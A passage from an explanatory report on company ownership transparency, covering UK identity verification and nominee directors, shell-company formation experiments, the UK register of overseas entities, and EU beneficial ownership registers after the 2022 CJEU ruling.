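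Some companies became 5.4 to 12.6 percentage points more likely to file their confirmation statements early, an administrative loophole that let them defer verification by up to a year. For example, if Millbrook's next statement was due in December 2025, it could file at the start of November, before the rules changed, without any codes. Its next statement would then not be due until late 2026. This was lawful, and an accountant might have done it for dozens of clients just to avoid an unfamiliar system. *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*, from the industry news site Biometric Update, mentions complaints from businesses that One Login was clunky and unreliable. Early filing alone is therefore weak evidence against a company. However, a shell company needed for only a few months can serve its purpose within the extra year.

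Bomare and colleagues also gave each ACSP a risk score. The 10% of ACSPs with the highest scores performed 40.7% of all ACSP checks on beneficial owners based abroad. Some concentration is expected because large firms have more clients, but the researchers found that this share was disproportionately high compared with the same ACSPs' share of checks on UK-based owners.

A high score shows where a careless or corrupt check would do most harm, but it does not prove that a firm passed anyone it should have refused. Owners abroad are the hardest for British police to visit, and Companies House does not normally see copies of their documents. It could use its power to demand records from the highest-scoring firms first. The researchers recommend closer supervision of ACSPs and monitoring for suspicious ownership patterns, which identity verification alone cannot detect. They also want Companies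 House to treat strategic early filing as a signal for targeted enforcement.

### Letters, penalties and three convictions

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance, according to figures Spotlight on Corruption obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. People who ignore a letter may face a financial penalty, referral to the Insolvency Service (the agency that investigates and disqualifies directors) or prosecution. Companies House is likely to regard a case as serious after three or more offences in five years, and it prioritises cases with fraudulent identity documents or evidence of crime.

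The penalties published by Companies House (2024) are modest, at £250 for a first minor offence and £2,000 for a fourth very serious one. Anyone who complies within 28 days of the warning notice pays no penalty.

The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions for identity verification offences on 16 September 2026, at City of London Magistrates' Court. Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes three defendants from two companies:

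| What the director did | Fine | Total with costs and surcharge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed accounts and took part in board decisions while unverified | £166 | £317 |
| Verified his own identity, but let that colleague continue as a director | £307 | £515 |
| Signed and delivered accounts while unverified | £80 | £197 |

The court also convicted all three over late confirmation statements. The two directors who had been unverified passed the check before the hearing, one in May and the other in early September, around nine months late. They were evidently real people who had delayed verification. The largest fine went to a man with a verified identity, which gives every director a reason to press unverified colleagues to complete the check.

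These sums may well be enough to persuade an honest director who is late to verify. Verification through One Login is free and often quick, while even the cheapest of these cases ended in a conviction and a bill of nearly £200. The deterrent is weakened by the low chance of prosecution, with only three convictions compared with 983,000 letters. A director who knows this may decide to wait for a warning notice, because complying then still costs nothing.

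The fines are negligible for organised crime. A £2,000 penalty would have made little difference to Zedcex, which handled hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024 alone. Companies House can do more damage by refusing service. Without a verified director, nobody can form a new company, and an existing one cannot file its confirmation statement. The registrar also plans to add a note to the public register beside people who have missed their deadline, which would warn banks and suppliers even without a prosecution, but by November it had not announced a starting date.

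These sanctions do not apply to a nominee who verifies on time. Two of the defendants had acted as directors without verifying, and the third had let one of them continue. A paid nominee can verify his identity in minutes, and higher fines for missing the deadline would only encourage him to do so sooner.

### A paid nominee with a real passport

Suppose Vera Lang wants a new company, Fernhill Trading Ltd, to receive the proceeds of a fraud, and does not want her name on it.

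Before November 2025 Lang could have invented an owner, as someone apparently did with "Elizabeth Newman". She would now need a genuine identity document and a person whose face matches it. She could try a stolen identity, but a stranger's name and date of birth are no longer enough, because the check also requires the stranger's passport and face. This is a substantial improvement. Between March 2024 and May 2026 Companies House removed 73,000 incorporation documents, 145,000 registered office addresses and 115,000 officers' addresses that it suspected had been used without consent. The removals began 20 months before verification became compulsory, so these figures show the size of the problem rather than the success of the new check.

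Forgery and impersonation remain possible, including with AI-made documents. Companies House says verification makes impersonation "much more difficult for criminals" but "not impossible".

There are also signs that some directors on the register cannot pass identity verification. Shareflo, which sells shareholder-management software, analysed more than 3 million active private companies in *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*. It found 52,397 that were materially overdue with their confirmation statements on 1 September 2026 and had not been similarly late a year earlier. By 19 September, 13,401 had caught up. Of the 38,996 still overdue, 33,675 had at least one director with no sign of verification anywhere on the register.

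Shareflo thinks many of these directors cannot prove who they are. Some may not exist, but others may have moved abroad, abandoned a failing business or not read their post. A quarter of the original group complied in under three weeks, which looks more like ordinary lateness than fraud. The figure of 33,675 is best read as an upper limit on the number of companies in this group with an invented director, and the true number may be far lower.

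Lang's remaining option is to pay Reed. Reed opens the One Login app, scans his own passport and face, and receives a code. He uses it to become Fernhill's only director, declares that he owns all the shares, and supplies the code again as the person with significant control (PSC) within 14 days. Every detail that Companies House verified is true, but Reed's claim to be the PSC is false because the nominee rule treats his shares as Lang's. Verification does not test that claim, so Fernhill's entry will look as sound as an honest one-man company's.

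An ACSP that follows the published standard would reach the same result. Its employee might wonder why a man with no business experience is setting up a trading company, and might ask who is paying. Those questions would show good judgement, but they go beyond the identity standard, which covers checking the passport and matching it to the person's face.

Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) described real people, often recruited through Facebook, who lend their names to companies they do not control. It predicted that identity checks would lead fraudsters to recruit more of them. In November 2025 the fraud expert Graham Barrow told The Times, according to Biometric Update, that people were receiving £500 to become "ghost directors" and that British proxies were already fronting significantly more companies under overseas control. His account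 is an informed impression rather than a count, so the size of the switch to real people remains unknown.

The reform could still reduce fraud even if many fraudsters switched to nominees. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 fraudulent companies, 600 have invented owners and 400 have nominees. If verification eliminates the invented owners but half of those fraudsters hire nominees instead, the number of fraudulent companies falls to 700, all of them with nominees. A count of invented owners would show that verification had eliminated them, even though the number of companies with nominees had risen by 75%.

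Lang must also find someone willing, pay him the £500, and trust him not to talk or empty the bank account. That is a real burden for a fraudster who forms companies by the hundred, but a minor one for someone hiding a warehouse or a large bribe. Warnings may raise the fee people demand. Companies House tells users not to sell their identity and says they will be legally responsible for debts that criminals take out in their name. PQ Magazine's *Don't be a muppet* reports that Tax Policy Associates wants stronger, prominent warnings on the incorporation website about penalties and criminal liability for people who agree to be directors on paper and follow someone else's instructions.

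### What a verified name gives an investigator

When Companies House removed Newman's entry from Zedcex, it had no one to question, because Newman did not exist. At Fernhill, the police would have a better starting point because they could question Reed. They would know his date of birth and home address, and if he had used an ACSP, they could find out which firm checked him and what documents it saw. His bank records might show who paid the £500, and his phone might show who gave the instructions. Reed may have little to tell them if the payer used cash and a false name on Facebook.

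Investigators also have some leverage over Reed. HMRC's *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, guidance from the UK tax authority, says that the person registered as director is legally responsible for a director's duties, even if that person is only a figurehead. Reed therefore cannot defend himself by saying he merely signed what Lang sent him, which gives him a motive to cooperate.

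The authorities could bring such a case against Neville Taylor because he was registered under his real name. Companies House listed him as a director of more than 400 companies. According to *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*, a government announcement, Atherton Corporate (UK) Ltd paid him to replace the directors of 12 companies that had stopped trading but had not entered liquidation. Taylor made little or no attempt to secure their records and assets, and more than £7.6 million in assets was unaccounted for. The authorities disqualified him for nine years and named the firm that had paid him, but the ban did not recover the missing assets.

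The personal code should make people like Taylor easier to spot, because Companies House can group the roles that share a code instead of matching names, birth dates and addresses. Outsiders still have to match names, because people must keep their codes confidential. Grouping by code will not single out Reed if Lang uses him only once, and she could pay 300 different people £500 each for a total of £150,000.

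## Checks left to professionals: the shell-company experiments and the UK register of overseas entities

Governments rely on accountants and formation agents to find out who really owns a company because these firms deal with the client, while the company registrar sees only the form they prepare. They may know who telephoned, who paid and who seemed to be giving the orders. But the client also pays their fee, and they may lose it if they ask too many questions.

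### Emails from invented customers

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In each email, they posed as one of 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. They asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm would need.

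The researchers varied the customer and assigned the versions at random. In the baseline version, he came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The "corruption" customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. The "terrorism" customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who advised Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. In other versions, the customer mentioned FATF's identification rule, warned of penalties for ignoring it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

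A reply counted as compliant if the firm demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if it asked for weaker proof. Of all the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. One firm offered the terrorism customer an anonymous company for an extra $25.

The table gives the results outside the main US sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

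| Customer | Offered a company without any ID | Demanded certified ID | Did not reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offered extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

FATF wants firms to check riskier customers more closely. In the experiments, the customer who posed a corruption risk was about as likely as the baseline customer to get an anonymous company, and less likely to have to provide a certified passport. Firms were warier of the customer who posed a terrorism risk, but they showed this mainly by not replying.

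Findley and colleagues conclude that many providers "can be bribed", but their figures only partly support this. The offer of money made firms less likely to insist on certified documents. It did not make them more likely to waive identification altogether, and the share that waived it fell, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Some of the firms that never replied might have been screening out suspicious customers. To test this, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless email asking whether they were still in business. About nine in ten ignored that too, so suspicion probably explains little of the silence.

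### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Findley and colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to be offered a company without any ID. The average was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in other developing countries and only 7.8 in the developed countries of the OECD. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the separate US sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, and only ten replies met the full standard. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in OECD countries were less compliant than those in developing countries.

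Regulation is one likely reason. Under pressure from richer countries, many havens had begun to license and audit company formation firms, while the United States did not license them. Several countries that regulated these firms had almost perfect records.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the results with how strict each jurisdiction's written rules were in 2010. Strictness accounted for about 17% of the variation in compliance, so the rules seem to matter, but much less than how firms respond to them.

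The same paper reports a second round of about 5,400 emails in 2020 and 2021. The share of approaches that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers had searched harder for firms this time, and the industry had changed, so the apparent decline in compliance may come from the sample. Still, the results showed no improvement after a decade of new beneficial ownership laws.

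Both rounds have a limitation that makes the results look better than they are. The researchers scored firms on whether they asked for the customer's identity document, not on whether they asked if he was acting for someone else, so a firm that accepted a nominee's certified passport would have earned full marks. (In the other direction, the researchers never bought a company, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the order.)

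### Banks

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account, and banks are more heavily regulated than formation agents. In a later experiment, described in *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. The experiment involved 12 companies, 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some of the companies came from known secrecy havens, others from countries with a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, and the baseline companies from Australia and New Zealand.

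Banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies. The terrorism profile was again a partial exception, with more banks refusing or not replying. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, so any representative's passport would have been enough. Lang could send Reed to such a bank, and Reed would not have to lie about owning the company.

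Banks were no keener on a company with $30 million in annual revenue than on one with $500,000, so greed does not explain the pattern well. Findley and colleagues suggest that staff follow fixed routines regardless of the customer. If so, rewriting the standard account-opening email to ask for the beneficial owner's passport might achieve more than another warning about risk.

### A register that can block a sale

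Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed the UK to create a register of overseas entities. Its design included a role for professionals from the start. The register opened that August, with a first deadline of 31 January 2023. A foreign company that buys, sells or transfers UK property must register, name its beneficial owners or managing officers, and update the entry every year, according to Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026). In England and Wales, the duty also covers foreign companies that already owned land acquired in 1999 or later.

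A UK-regulated professional, called a verification agent, must verify the information. The register of overseas entities therefore had outside checks more than three years before the UK company register did.

Suppose Oakhurst Holdings, Lang's foreign shell company, buys the warehouse from Millbrook. Oakhurst must now register and name her. If it doesn't, the authorities can freeze its land title to stop it selling. Freezing the title is a better sanction than striking a company off, because Lang can replace a dissolved shell company in a day but can't move the warehouse. The freeze is weakest against an owner who doesn't plan to sell or borrow against the property, since it may not affect her for decades.

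Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) explain in *Catch me if you can* that agents verify the details of the owners a company declares, but not a statement that it has no registrable owner. Oakhurst could therefore avoid the check on its owners by declaring none. The paper also cites a legal review that found the process effective at checking identity but not status.

### How many owners remained unknown

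Advani and colleagues at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick searched the new register, as it stood on 1 August 2023, for each company on the Land Registry's list of properties held by overseas companies. They found 152,000 such properties in England and Wales. For 109,000 of them, or 71%, essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public.

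Some companies had not registered. The two datasets share no identification number, so the researchers had to match companies by name, and a spelling mistake could make a registered company look absent. They searched the register by hand for a random 100 of the unmatched companies and found 13. After allowing for missed matches, purchases before 1999 and companies that had since sold their property, they estimated that between 3,400 and 4,900 companies were breaking the law, or 12–17% of the overseas entities that owned property. That was still a big improvement on February 2023. Cowdock's *Through the Keyhole* reported that about 14,500 companies could not be found on the register then.

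Most of the missing information had other causes, and some properties had several:

- Trusts were part of the ownership structure of 69,000 properties.
- Companies named another company as an owner for 69,000, and for 8,000 of these there seemed to be no legal basis for the entry.
- Companies declared no beneficial owner at all for about 11,000.

The 71% measures what the public could not find out, and much of that secrecy was lawful. The government objected that the register should reveal who owns the overseas company, who may not be the owner of the property. Suppose Reed really does own Oakhurst, and Oakhurst holds the warehouse in trust for Lang. An entry naming Reed is correct about the company but doesn't show that Lang benefits from the warehouse. Even when they adopted the government's narrower view and included information that only officials could see, Advani and colleagues found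 essential details missing for 31% of the properties.

Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (January 2026) updated the analysis. The group judged that the real owner was hidden for 44% of the nearly 100,000 properties covered. These were held by companies that had not registered (8%), named only a foreign company (5%), claimed to have no beneficial owner (10%) or named only trustees (21%). The two teams counted properties and hidden owners differently, so the fall from 71% to 44% is not evidence of progress. Tax Policy Associates saw little overall change.

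Its breakdown by date of purchase is more informative:

| Date of purchase | Company not registered | Company declares no beneficial owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2022 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2023 | 1.7% | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 1.8% | 11.4% |
| 2025 | 1.0% | 19.2% |

Almost all buyers now register, probably because their lawyers and lenders insist on it. But the share that declare no beneficial owner has doubled, and agents do not have to verify that declaration. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. More purchases by pension funds and other widely held investors, which often have no owner above 25%, could also have raised the share. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

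A few large owners also distort the totals. Profitable Plots, a Singapore company whose directors went to prison for fraud, holds more than 1,000 of the roughly 8,200 properties with unregistered owners, though it probably isn't hiding a beneficial owner.

The authorities have done little to enforce the register. In its first two years they issued 444 fines and collected 14, and Tax Policy Associates knew of no prosecutions.

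### Trusts and letters of wishes

In a trust, a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who holds them for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. Lang could transfer her Oakhurst shares to a professional trustee in Jersey, with her family as beneficiaries, and send the trustee a "letter of wishes" explaining what she would like done with the warehouse. Such letters aren't binding, but trustees usually follow them. The public entry for Oakhurst would name the trustee.

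There is a dispute over whether it must also name Lang. The trustees who spoke to Tax Policy Associates argue that a client like her influences only one of the hundreds of trusts they run, and so has no significant influence over the trustee company. Tax Policy Associates replies that the legal test is influence over the activities of the trust, and that her trust does nothing except hold her property. It understands that the Department for Business and Trade agrees. A letter from the UK Government (2026) to a parliamentary committee describes the same test for UK companies, under which a beneficiary with significant influence over a trust's activities is registrable.

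Tax Policy Associates has the better argument on the wording of the law. Applying it is harder, because outsiders cannot see the letters or know how faithfully a trustee follows them. But of the 201 professional trustees on the register, 181 had never disclosed an individual behind a trust. If all the trustee-only entries were correct, the share of properties with a hidden owner would drop from 44% to about 23%, so nearly half of the headline figure depends on this legal question.

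### The Barrowman companies

Tax Policy Associates has also examined what verification agents do in practice by looking at companies connected with the businessman Douglas Barrowman, whose Knox group sells tax and legal services from the Isle of Man. Tax Policy Associates identified 27 companies, 13 foreign and 14 British, that it says unlawfully failed to disclose their owners.

One of the foreign companies, Chester Ventures, had paid £9.25 million for a townhouse in Belgravia, London. Its entry on the overseas register listed two companies as its owners. The first was "Soldaldo PTC Limited", number 1814078. Tax Policy Associates could find only a Soldaldo (PTC) Limited, number 1814077, which did not report its own owner. The second was Knox House Trustees Limited, an Isle of Man company. The verification agent, FCLS, had passed the entry. It had also passed the entries of three more companies,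 all with property in Glasgow, that listed the same misspelt owner.

Chester Ventures later replaced both names with a UK company, Knox House Trustees (UK) Limited. That company's registered person with significant control was Arthur Lancaster, an accountant whom Tax Policy Associates calls a "front man" for Barrowman. It points out that Lancaster was also the registered controller of PPE Medpro, which Barrowman had since admitted controlling. Several of the other British companies had named current or former Knox employees. One company registered Barrowman himself for one day in January 2021, then replaced him with the group's deputy chairman.

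Employees can own companies, so these entries are only circumstantial evidence of nominees. At least two of the foreign companies seemed to be genuine businesses that had merely hired Knox, and Tax Policy Associates accepts that others may belong to clients. The entries in which British companies named Isle of Man companies as their controllers are simpler to judge, because the rules do not allow them.

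The case against FCLS is also narrower than it first appeared. Tax Policy Associates agreed with a reader of the article that a foreign trustee company can sometimes be a valid entry, and that an agent has to confirm only the information it receives, not look for owners the company has left out.

Even so, an agent's core job is to confirm a declared owner's name and number, and according to Tax Policy Associates, FCLS let the same wrong name through four times. Tax Policy Associates wants Companies House to bar the firm from acting as an agent and prosecutors to consider charges. Its article includes no reply from Barrowman or FCLS, and its conclusions are accusations, not court findings.

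An outsider could find the misspelling in the published entries but could not tell from them who was behind the trustees, because that information was in files the public could not yet see.

### Opening the trust files

When a trustee is the registrable owner of an overseas entity, Companies House must receive details of the trust, including its settlors and beneficiaries. At first only government bodies could see these details. Withers, a law firm that advises property investors, reports in *UK Register of overseas entities* (2026) that from 31 August 2025 anyone could apply for them, but had to supply the name of the trust, which an outsider would rarely know. On 7 July 2026 the government dropped that condition. An applicant now needs only the name of the overseas entity, which is public, and £55. Withers reports that one request took less than 24 hours.

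A journalist who suspects that Lang is behind Oakhurst can therefore find out who is behind the trustee for £55. But checking 1,000 entities one at a time would cost £55,000, and anyone who asks about several in one application must show a legitimate interest, such as an investigation into money laundering. Nobody can download all the trust files and search them for patterns, as Global Witness did with the UK company register.

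Withers objects that the change invites speculative searches for information, and that applicants can avoid the legitimate-interest test by filing many single requests. It also considers the rules uneven, because a trust that holds land directly or through a UK company faces less exposure.

Families with no connection to crime may have good reasons to keep an inheritance private, but the exemptions are narrow. Companies House generally withholds children's details, and adults must show a serious risk of violence or intimidation to have theirs withheld.

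The accuracy of trust details also depends on what the trustee files. In 2023 Advani and colleagues estimated that no arm of government received any information about the trusts behind 17,000 properties where the overseas company was itself the trustee. A second reform should reduce that number. According to CMS's *Non-UK trusts holding UK land*, most foreign trusts with UK land on 30 June 2026 have to join the tax authority's separate trust register, regardless of when they bought the land.

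### Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man

Companies from the three Crown Dependencies, self-governing islands for which Britain is responsible, hold just over half of the properties in Tax Policy Associates' data, and about 70% of those with only trustees as declared owners. The dependencies' own registers could therefore fill many of the gaps in the British one. Jersey's formation agents also did very well in the email experiment, so the information in its register may be better than average, but the public cannot see it.

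The islands promised public registers in 2019, but paused the plan after a legal challenge in the EU and said they would instead give access to people with a legitimate interest. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II*, published on 23 November 2026, assessed their laws and plans. None of the three had introduced this access by 10 July 2026, the deadline for EU members.

The plans are also narrower than the EU's rules. Journalists and campaign groups could apply case by case if they work on preventing money laundering, but investigating the underlying crime, such as bribery, does not appear to qualify them. Other members of the public could not apply at all. Owners could ask who had looked them up, and only Guernsey has confirmed that it would refuse to tell them, so a reporter looking into a violent criminal might reasonably decide not to apply.

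The islands would not disclose former owners either, so investigators would lose the kind of old entry that helped link Zedcex to Babak Zanjani.

Transparency International UK credits the islands with sound definitions of beneficial ownership, strong enforcement powers, and register access for their own authorities and regulated firms. The UK Government still expects the islands to make their registers fully public eventually, but says it does not legislate for them on domestic matters without their consent, except in very limited circumstances.

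### Asking nominees to identify themselves

All these checks would be easier if nominees had to say they were nominees. Advani and colleagues recommended in 2023 that nominees and trustees on the UK company register should report whom they act for. The government opposed an amendment to that effect at the time, though ministers can now require some of this reporting by regulation.

Hong Kong is considering making nominee status public. The proposal is part of a consultation by the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau, *Strengthening Hong Kong’s Status as an International Asset and Wealth Management Centre* (2026), which runs from 30 November 2026 to 29 January 2027. The government wants to meet the standards that FATF tightened in 2022 and 2023.

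Since 2018, most Hong Kong companies have had to keep a list of their significant controllers, but they do not send it to the Companies Registry, and only law enforcement officers can inspect it. A company that keeps no list can be fined HK$25,000, plus HK$700 for each further day. Also since 2018, firms that provide company services have needed a licence and must pass a fit-and-proper test.

With a public label, anyone dealing with a company would know to ask who was behind the name. Like other disclosure rules for nominees, it would work better for these licensed firms than for an informal nominee like Reed. If he kept quiet, prosecutors could charge him with a clear false statement or omission, but they would still need evidence of his arrangement with Lang.

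## The EU registers after the 2022 ruling on public access

For a few years, EU law required member states to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of a company, as the UK still does. The EU's highest court struck down that requirement in November 2022. In much of the EU, people outside government and regulated firms must now show a legitimate interest, meaning a reason tied to fighting money laundering, before they can see the data.

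The EU had started from a similar position. In 2015 its fourth anti-money-laundering directive required every member country to set up a central register. (Each country puts a directive into effect through its own laws.) Authorities had full access, banks and other regulated firms could check their customers, and everyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define. According to Transparency International EU's *Public access to beneficial ownership registers in the European Union* (2026), national practice diverged as a result, and some countries restricted access arbitrarily.

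The fifth anti-money-laundering directive, of 2018, dropped the requirement to show a legitimate interest. By January 2020 every EU country had to let the public see at least the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and extent of the interest held. According to the directive's preamble, which the CJEU's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) quotes, publicity would help investigations and let anyone dealing with a company know who was behind it. Many countries were late. In early 2021 only Bulgaria, Denmark, Latvia, Luxembourg and Slovenia had registers that were both public and free, according to OCCRP's *Frequently asked questions*.

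### OpenLux

Luxembourg's register opened in March 2019. Foreigners control nearly 90% of the country's companies, and about 40% only hold assets, so the register interested people far beyond Luxembourg. But users could search it only by company. A reporter who wanted to know what a politician owned had to guess the company's name first.

The French newspaper Le Monde got round this by copying 3.3 million records from the website. OCCRP's data team made them searchable by person, and reporters from several countries went through the results, which they published as "OpenLux" in February 2021. Agence Europe's *Six years after LuxLeaks* gives the counts for 140,165 active entities:

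| What the entity had filed | Entities | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one beneficial owner | 72,350 | 52% |
| A declaration that named no real owner | about 41,500 | 30% |
| Nothing | about 25,000 | 18% |

Luxembourg's government said the register was about 90% complete. Much of its disagreement with the journalists is about what counts as an entry. If declarations that name no owner are counted, the register was about 81% complete by the journalists' own figures.

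A declaration that names no owner is often lawful. If nobody reaches the threshold, Luxembourg follows the FATF fallback and has the company list its senior managers instead. OCCRP's *Shedding Light on Big Secrets in Tiny Luxembourg* (2021) found that almost a third of companies, and more than 90% of one type of mutual fund, had listed such managers. A fund with thousands of small investors may well have no owner to declare.

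That explanation does not cover every fund. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and the Anticorruption Data Collective looked at 719 funds registered in both Luxembourg and the United States. Of the 112 that had reported beneficial owners to the American securities regulator, only 17 had also done so in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's government replied that the two sources were not comparable. The definitions may differ, but if so, Luxembourg's left out people whom the funds had named to the American regulator.

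The reporters also found dozens of declared owners who were children, dead people or obvious proxies. One disputed entry was for the Luxembourg company that owns the Château Louis XIV, a $300 million house near Paris. Press reports had identified the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, as the real owner, but the register listed three Saudis close to him. As with Tom Reed at Millbrook Ltd, the entry was complete, and only outside information gave reason to doubt it.

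Luxembourg could fine companies up to €1.25 million for false or missing declarations. OCCRP knew of one fine, for €2,500. The registry had 59 employees for more than 120,000 companies, or over 2,000 companies per employee.

In 2020, for the first time, more companies left Luxembourg's company register than joined it. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how secretive the financial centre had been. Some owners may have closed companies to avoid naming themselves, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and we can't separate the two causes from the timing alone.

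The best evidence for public access comes from individual cases. Luxembourg company data helped OCCRP show that Riad Salameh, the governor of Lebanon's central bank, had built up more than $100 million in offshore assets. European authorities later froze many of his properties and accounts (OCCRP, *The EU Ruling on Ownership Transparency and What It Means for Journalists*, 2023).

### The judgment of 22 November 2022

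The case, described in *CJEU* (Zigo, 2023), began with two requests to hide entries in the same register. One concerned "WM", the beneficial owner of a property company. His work took him to unstable countries with a lot of crime, and the company argued that a public entry would expose him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. (Luxembourg media later identified him as Patrick Hansen, founder of the private-jet company Luxaviation.) The other came from a company called Sovim, which argued that publishing its owner's details breached the owner's rights even without any special danger.

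Luxembourg Business Registers, which runs the register, refused both. The two cases went to a Luxembourg court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether public access was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8).

In January 2022, Advocate General Pitruzzella, the Court's adviser on the case, said he thought the interference with these rights was moderate because the basic details were few and not very sensitive. He recommended keeping public access but barring countries from publishing more than a fixed list of details. He also wanted people who searched the registers to be identified.

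The Court went much further. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Publishing the data interferes with both rights. It does not matter that the data concern business, are not sensitive, or have caused the owner no inconvenience.
2. The interference is serious. Anyone can use the entries to build a profile of a person's wealth and investments, for reasons unconnected with money laundering. Once the data are online, people can keep copies and pass them on, and the owner can do little about it.
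3. The aim is legitimate. Preventing money laundering and terrorist financing can justify even a serious interference, and public access is a suitable means to that end. Transparency for its own sake is not enough, because that principle applies mainly to public bodies.
4. Access for everyone is not strictly necessary. The press, campaign groups and people who may do business with a company have a legitimate interest, so a register can serve them without serving everyone. The European Commission had objected that such an interest was hard to define, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to open the data to the whole public.
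5. The measure is also disproportionate. It was considerably more intrusive than the 2015 rules, and the Court saw no extra benefit that could make up for that. Countries could require users to register and could exempt owners in exceptional cases, but neither option protected owners well enough. Nor did the directive define precisely which data countries could publish.

The Court therefore declared the public-access provision invalid.

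The fourth and fifth steps decided the case, and both depend on a comparison with the 2015 rules. According to the CJEU's *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), a press release on the judgment, full publicity had to achieve something against money laundering that access for qualified people would not. OpenLux gives mixed evidence on this. The reporters would probably all have qualified as people with a legitimate interest, but they found their stories by copying the entire register and searching it by name, which they could not have done by submitting one request per company. The case for openness therefore rests partly on who may use the register and partly on how they may search it, and the Court's comparison dealt mainly with who may use it. A country could give approved reporters a full search function and still respect the judgment.

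### Objections to the ruling, and the case for it

OCCRP made three practical objections. An official who decides who counts as a journalist could delay an awkward investigation or turn away an unknown outlet from a distant country. Reporters who must name each company in advance cannot follow connections they have not yet discovered. A record of who looked up whom may put investigators at risk.

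According to the same article, ownership data help people who would never think of applying for access, such as an employee who has begun to suspect their employer. Such people are a harder problem for the legitimate-interest test because they may have no profession or organisation to cite.

Transparency International EU says there is no evidence that disclosure through beneficial ownership registers has led to privacy problems. The registers do not give a person's net worth or list a company's assets, and an owner can usually supply a work address. The group also argues that a company is legally separate from its owners and uses systems the state provides, so information about who owns it should be public.

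These replies are stronger against WM's fear of kidnapping than against Sovim's argument. The Court did not require proof of harm before finding an interference. A single entry reveals little, but a searchable register can bring together all of someone's companies, which is why reporters value it.

The number of people affected also supports the privacy case. The UK register lists millions of individual owners, and presumably few of them are involved in money laundering. Under full publicity, they all lose some privacy so that outsiders can find those few. Zigo notes that journalists and campaign groups can still apply for access, which may be less convenient for them but protects everyone else. He therefore questions whether permanent publication to the whole world is justified, though his argument is convincing only if applicants actually get access.

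### Fourteen countries put to the test

At least eight countries closed their registers to the public, including journalists, immediately after the judgment. In Luxembourg, even professionals with anti-money-laundering duties temporarily lost access because they had been using the public website, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss. The country then restored their access and arranged for its Press Council to manage access for national journalists.

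Fourteen countries formally kept their registers public, according to Transparency International EU. But many of these had long required users to identify themselves, pay a fee or download entries one at a time.

In 2025 Transparency International tested the other approach by applying for data in 14 countries that had legitimate-interest systems. Slovenia and Malta had introduced theirs only recently. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports very uneven results:

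| Country | What happened | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | Immediate access with an electronic ID | none |
| Belgium | Answer in under a week | none |
| France | Access after about 20 days | none |
| Austria | Access after about 20 days | €4 per extract |
| Ireland | Refusal on the same day | none |
| Hungary | Refusal after four months | about €3.80 per extract |
| Germany | No answer to a request from March 2025 | €1.65 per extract, plus VAT |
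| Spain | Broken login; the group's Spanish branch waited six months | none yet |

Malta takes applications by email and charges €5. Finland charges €200 for a general agreement, or €7 for a single request. Lithuania asked for two forms in Lithuanian, one with more than 20 questions.

The two refusals reveal more than the delays, because Ireland and Hungary both set conditions that went well beyond what the Court had required. Ireland gave access only if the company had links to a convicted person or held assets in a high-risk country. If Vera Lang had an Irish company and no criminal record, a reporter would first have to discover her involvement some other way, and might still be refused access. Hungary asked Transparency International to prove a legal, business, ownership or family tie to the company, which a reporter investigating strangers would not have, although Hungarian law gives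 these ties only as examples.

Even users who were granted access could usually view only one company at a time. Only France and Spain opened the whole register to approved users, while Finland and Lithuania offered this as an option. No country supplied historical data, such as the kind of old entry that helped expose Zedcex.

### Access under the sixth directive

The EU adopted its sixth anti-money-laundering directive in May 2024, partly to make the legitimate-interest test workable. Every country had until 10 July 2025 to offer people with a legitimate interest some route of access to the registers, and until 10 July 2026 to put in place the detailed rules on applicants, procedures and exemptions. Most of the remaining provisions take effect on 10 July 2027.

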